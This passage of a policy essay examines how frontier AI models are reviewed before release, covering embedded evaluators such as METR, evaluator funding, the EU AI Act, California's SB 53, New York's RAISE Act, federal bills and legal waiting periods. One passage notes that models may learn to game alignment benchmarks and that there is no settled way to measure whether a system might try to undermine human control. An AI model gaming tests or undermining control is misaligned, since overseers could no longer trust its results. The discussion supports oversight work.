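Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of the arrangement. METR's published criticism of the February risk report led the company to plan a revision, and a company that expelled its evaluators would have to explain why. But this pressure may fail when it matters most, because a company whose survival depended on a model might accept the embarrassment and release it over an evaluator's objection.

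An evaluator's funding can also compromise its independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to keep its client happy, even if it owns no shares in the client. There are also no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

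### What the law requires, and when

American state AI laws so far mostly require developers to disclose information about their models. EU law requires disclosure and also lets authorities keep a model off the market or remove it.

| Rule | What the developer owes | When | Can an authority stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A safety report to the European Commission's AI Office | By market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Yes, it can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
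| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report | Before deployment or at the same time | No, but it can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A similar public report | Before deployment or at the same time | No, but it can seek fines |

The EU Code's extra 15 business days are available only to a developer acting in good faith. After launch, the developer has to update its report if something materially undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. If a planned change would do this, the developer must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. It also updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code generally calls for outside evaluation too, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

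Although the Code is voluntary, the AI Act is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch, so people may already be using the model when the office reads the full report.

California's law has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

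SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries don't have to come before a model is used, so a developer could start using a new model internally the day after sending a summary and not mention it for almost three months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that first passed the legislature would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped this ban and mainly requires disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise describes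 both state laws as transparency legislation and argues that it's time for binding rules on release.

### Federal promises and proposals

By mid-2026, the federal government had moved towards testing but had not made it compulsory. Amodei called President Trump's executive order on AI an incremental step towards a larger role for government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that in June he wanted the order to go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

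In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, companies pledged to "partner" with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. That wording allows different arrangements. Anthropic cites the accord alongside its offer of employee-like access, while OpenAI says its more limited pilot fulfils the commitments it made there.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in when the government would act:

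- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers might therefore not know in advance what would lead to a refusal.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes it the clearest gate of the three.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

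The SAFE AI Act would give embedded evaluators a legal right to be inside AI companies, which METR lacks. But most of the law would not take effect for 18 months. At the rate of launches during David Robinson's years at OpenAI, one company would release about five frontier models in that time.

According to The Decoder, a framework Anthropic proposed in June would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

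Amodei's November principles would move review earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or deployed it internally. Parekh explains that government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases. These earlier reviews would cover the months of internal use that a review before launch misses.

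### A waiting period in law

Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve its successors. This would be firmer than Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait because managers couldn't waive it to catch up with a competitor. The competitor would also face the same rule.

A 60-day wait would also leave more time for outside evaluators. METR's pilot assessment covered 28 days. If an assessment of that length started on the first day of the wait, 32 days would remain to interpret the results and fix faults.

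As with Anthropic's wait, the extra time helps only if someone uses it to test the model, so Amodei's proposals for compulsory testing would have to apply during that time. A company could also sell the model to the public while it waited, unless another rule prevented that.

Embedded evaluators could help with enforcement. An outsider has little chance of noticing that researchers used a new model on day 20 to choose training data for the next one. An evaluator with access to internal tools and records might notice, although six people can't watch everything a large AI company does.

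### Firmer ground or more paperwork?

A legal deadline can strengthen an internal reviewer's position. Suppose a tester wants four more days to investigate a strange result. Without a rule, she has to persuade a product manager that the result is worth a delay. If the law forbids launch until the company has resolved the issue, a manager who wants to launch sooner has to find a lawful way around the rule, and the tester no longer looks responsible for the delay.

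How well a legal deadline protects testers' time depends on the kind of deadline. The report California requires is due when the model launches, so the deadline moves whenever the launch date does. A company that allowed one week for its tests, as OpenAI did for catastrophic risk before GPT-4o, could comply by accurately describing that week's work. The EU's deadline is similar, and a late report can arrive three weeks after launch. A minimum waiting period, or an assessment due before training starts, would do more to protect testers' time.

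Deadlines can also pressure regulators. If a licensing law gave officials a fixed number of days to approve a model, they might rush decisions as the deadline approached, as the FDA may have done with some drugs. The law could reduce this risk by not counting the days the developer spends answering questions.

The objection that legal duties turn review into paperwork is strongest where nobody knows how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models to game those tests. An auditor can confirm that a company wrote the required document without learning much about whether the model is safe.

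The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also criticizes OpenAI's proposed regime for explaining how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes the tests, thresholds and assessors. If Congress passed something like this, companies would know which state laws they no longer had to follow well before anyone knew how to check compliance with the federal law.

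Anthropic's February risk report was detailed and would go a long way towards satisfying a duty to disclose, yet METR found that its argument didn't adequately support its conclusion. Paperwork is more useful when it includes the company's argument, as this report did, because an informed outsider can then find the weak point and ask for a correction.

Liability would also discourage box-ticking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm caused by its carelessness. A company that filed a perfect report about a dangerous model would still have a reason to fix the model.

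A legal deadline probably helps internal reviewers get a review done, but does little for its quality unless someone competent reads the result. No one seems to have measured whether reviewers at AI companies gained influence after California's law took effect. Surveying reviewers before and after New York's law takes effect in January could provide some evidence, although many of the same companies already follow California's rules.

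### Who can afford to comply

Some compliance costs hardly depend on company size. If lawyers, reports and outside evaluators cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), they would equal 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation also matters less to the larger company, whereas the EU's maximum, 3% of turnover, grows with the company.

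Axios predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic does have that incentive, because it already pays for much of what it wants the law to require, so a new rule would add less to its costs than to a smaller competitor's. This is a reason to design the rules carefully, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

Lawmakers have exempted small developers to some extent. A start-up that builds on another company's model has few obligations under SB 53, and Amodei's November principles would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The burden would be heaviest for a newcomer about to reach the frontier, which would have to meet all the requirements for the first time while still earning much less than its rivals.

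Evaluators may be even harder to get than money. If every frontier developer had to host a team like METR's, the largest companies could outbid the rest for the few people who can do the work. Anthropic's proposal to have a body assign evaluators could prevent this if that body also ensured that smaller developers got one.

### Where compliance records exist

California should soon produce some of the first official figures. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, anonymised and combined. The attorney general will publish a similar summary of whistleblower warnings. The first few years of figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise in reported incidents could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies are reporting more honestly.

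Transparency reports are public, so a researcher could check whether each one appeared by launch day. The EU's fuller safety reports go to the AI Office, which can compare them across companies, but outsiders mostly can't. METR's reviews are a third record and include statements about what Anthropic made METR redact.

These records can show that a company filed a report on time, but not whether a reviewer's finding delayed or changed a release. The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic are among the few outsiders who could see that. They could publish how many findings they raised before each launch and how many of those the company had fixed by then, which would reveal little that a competitor could use.
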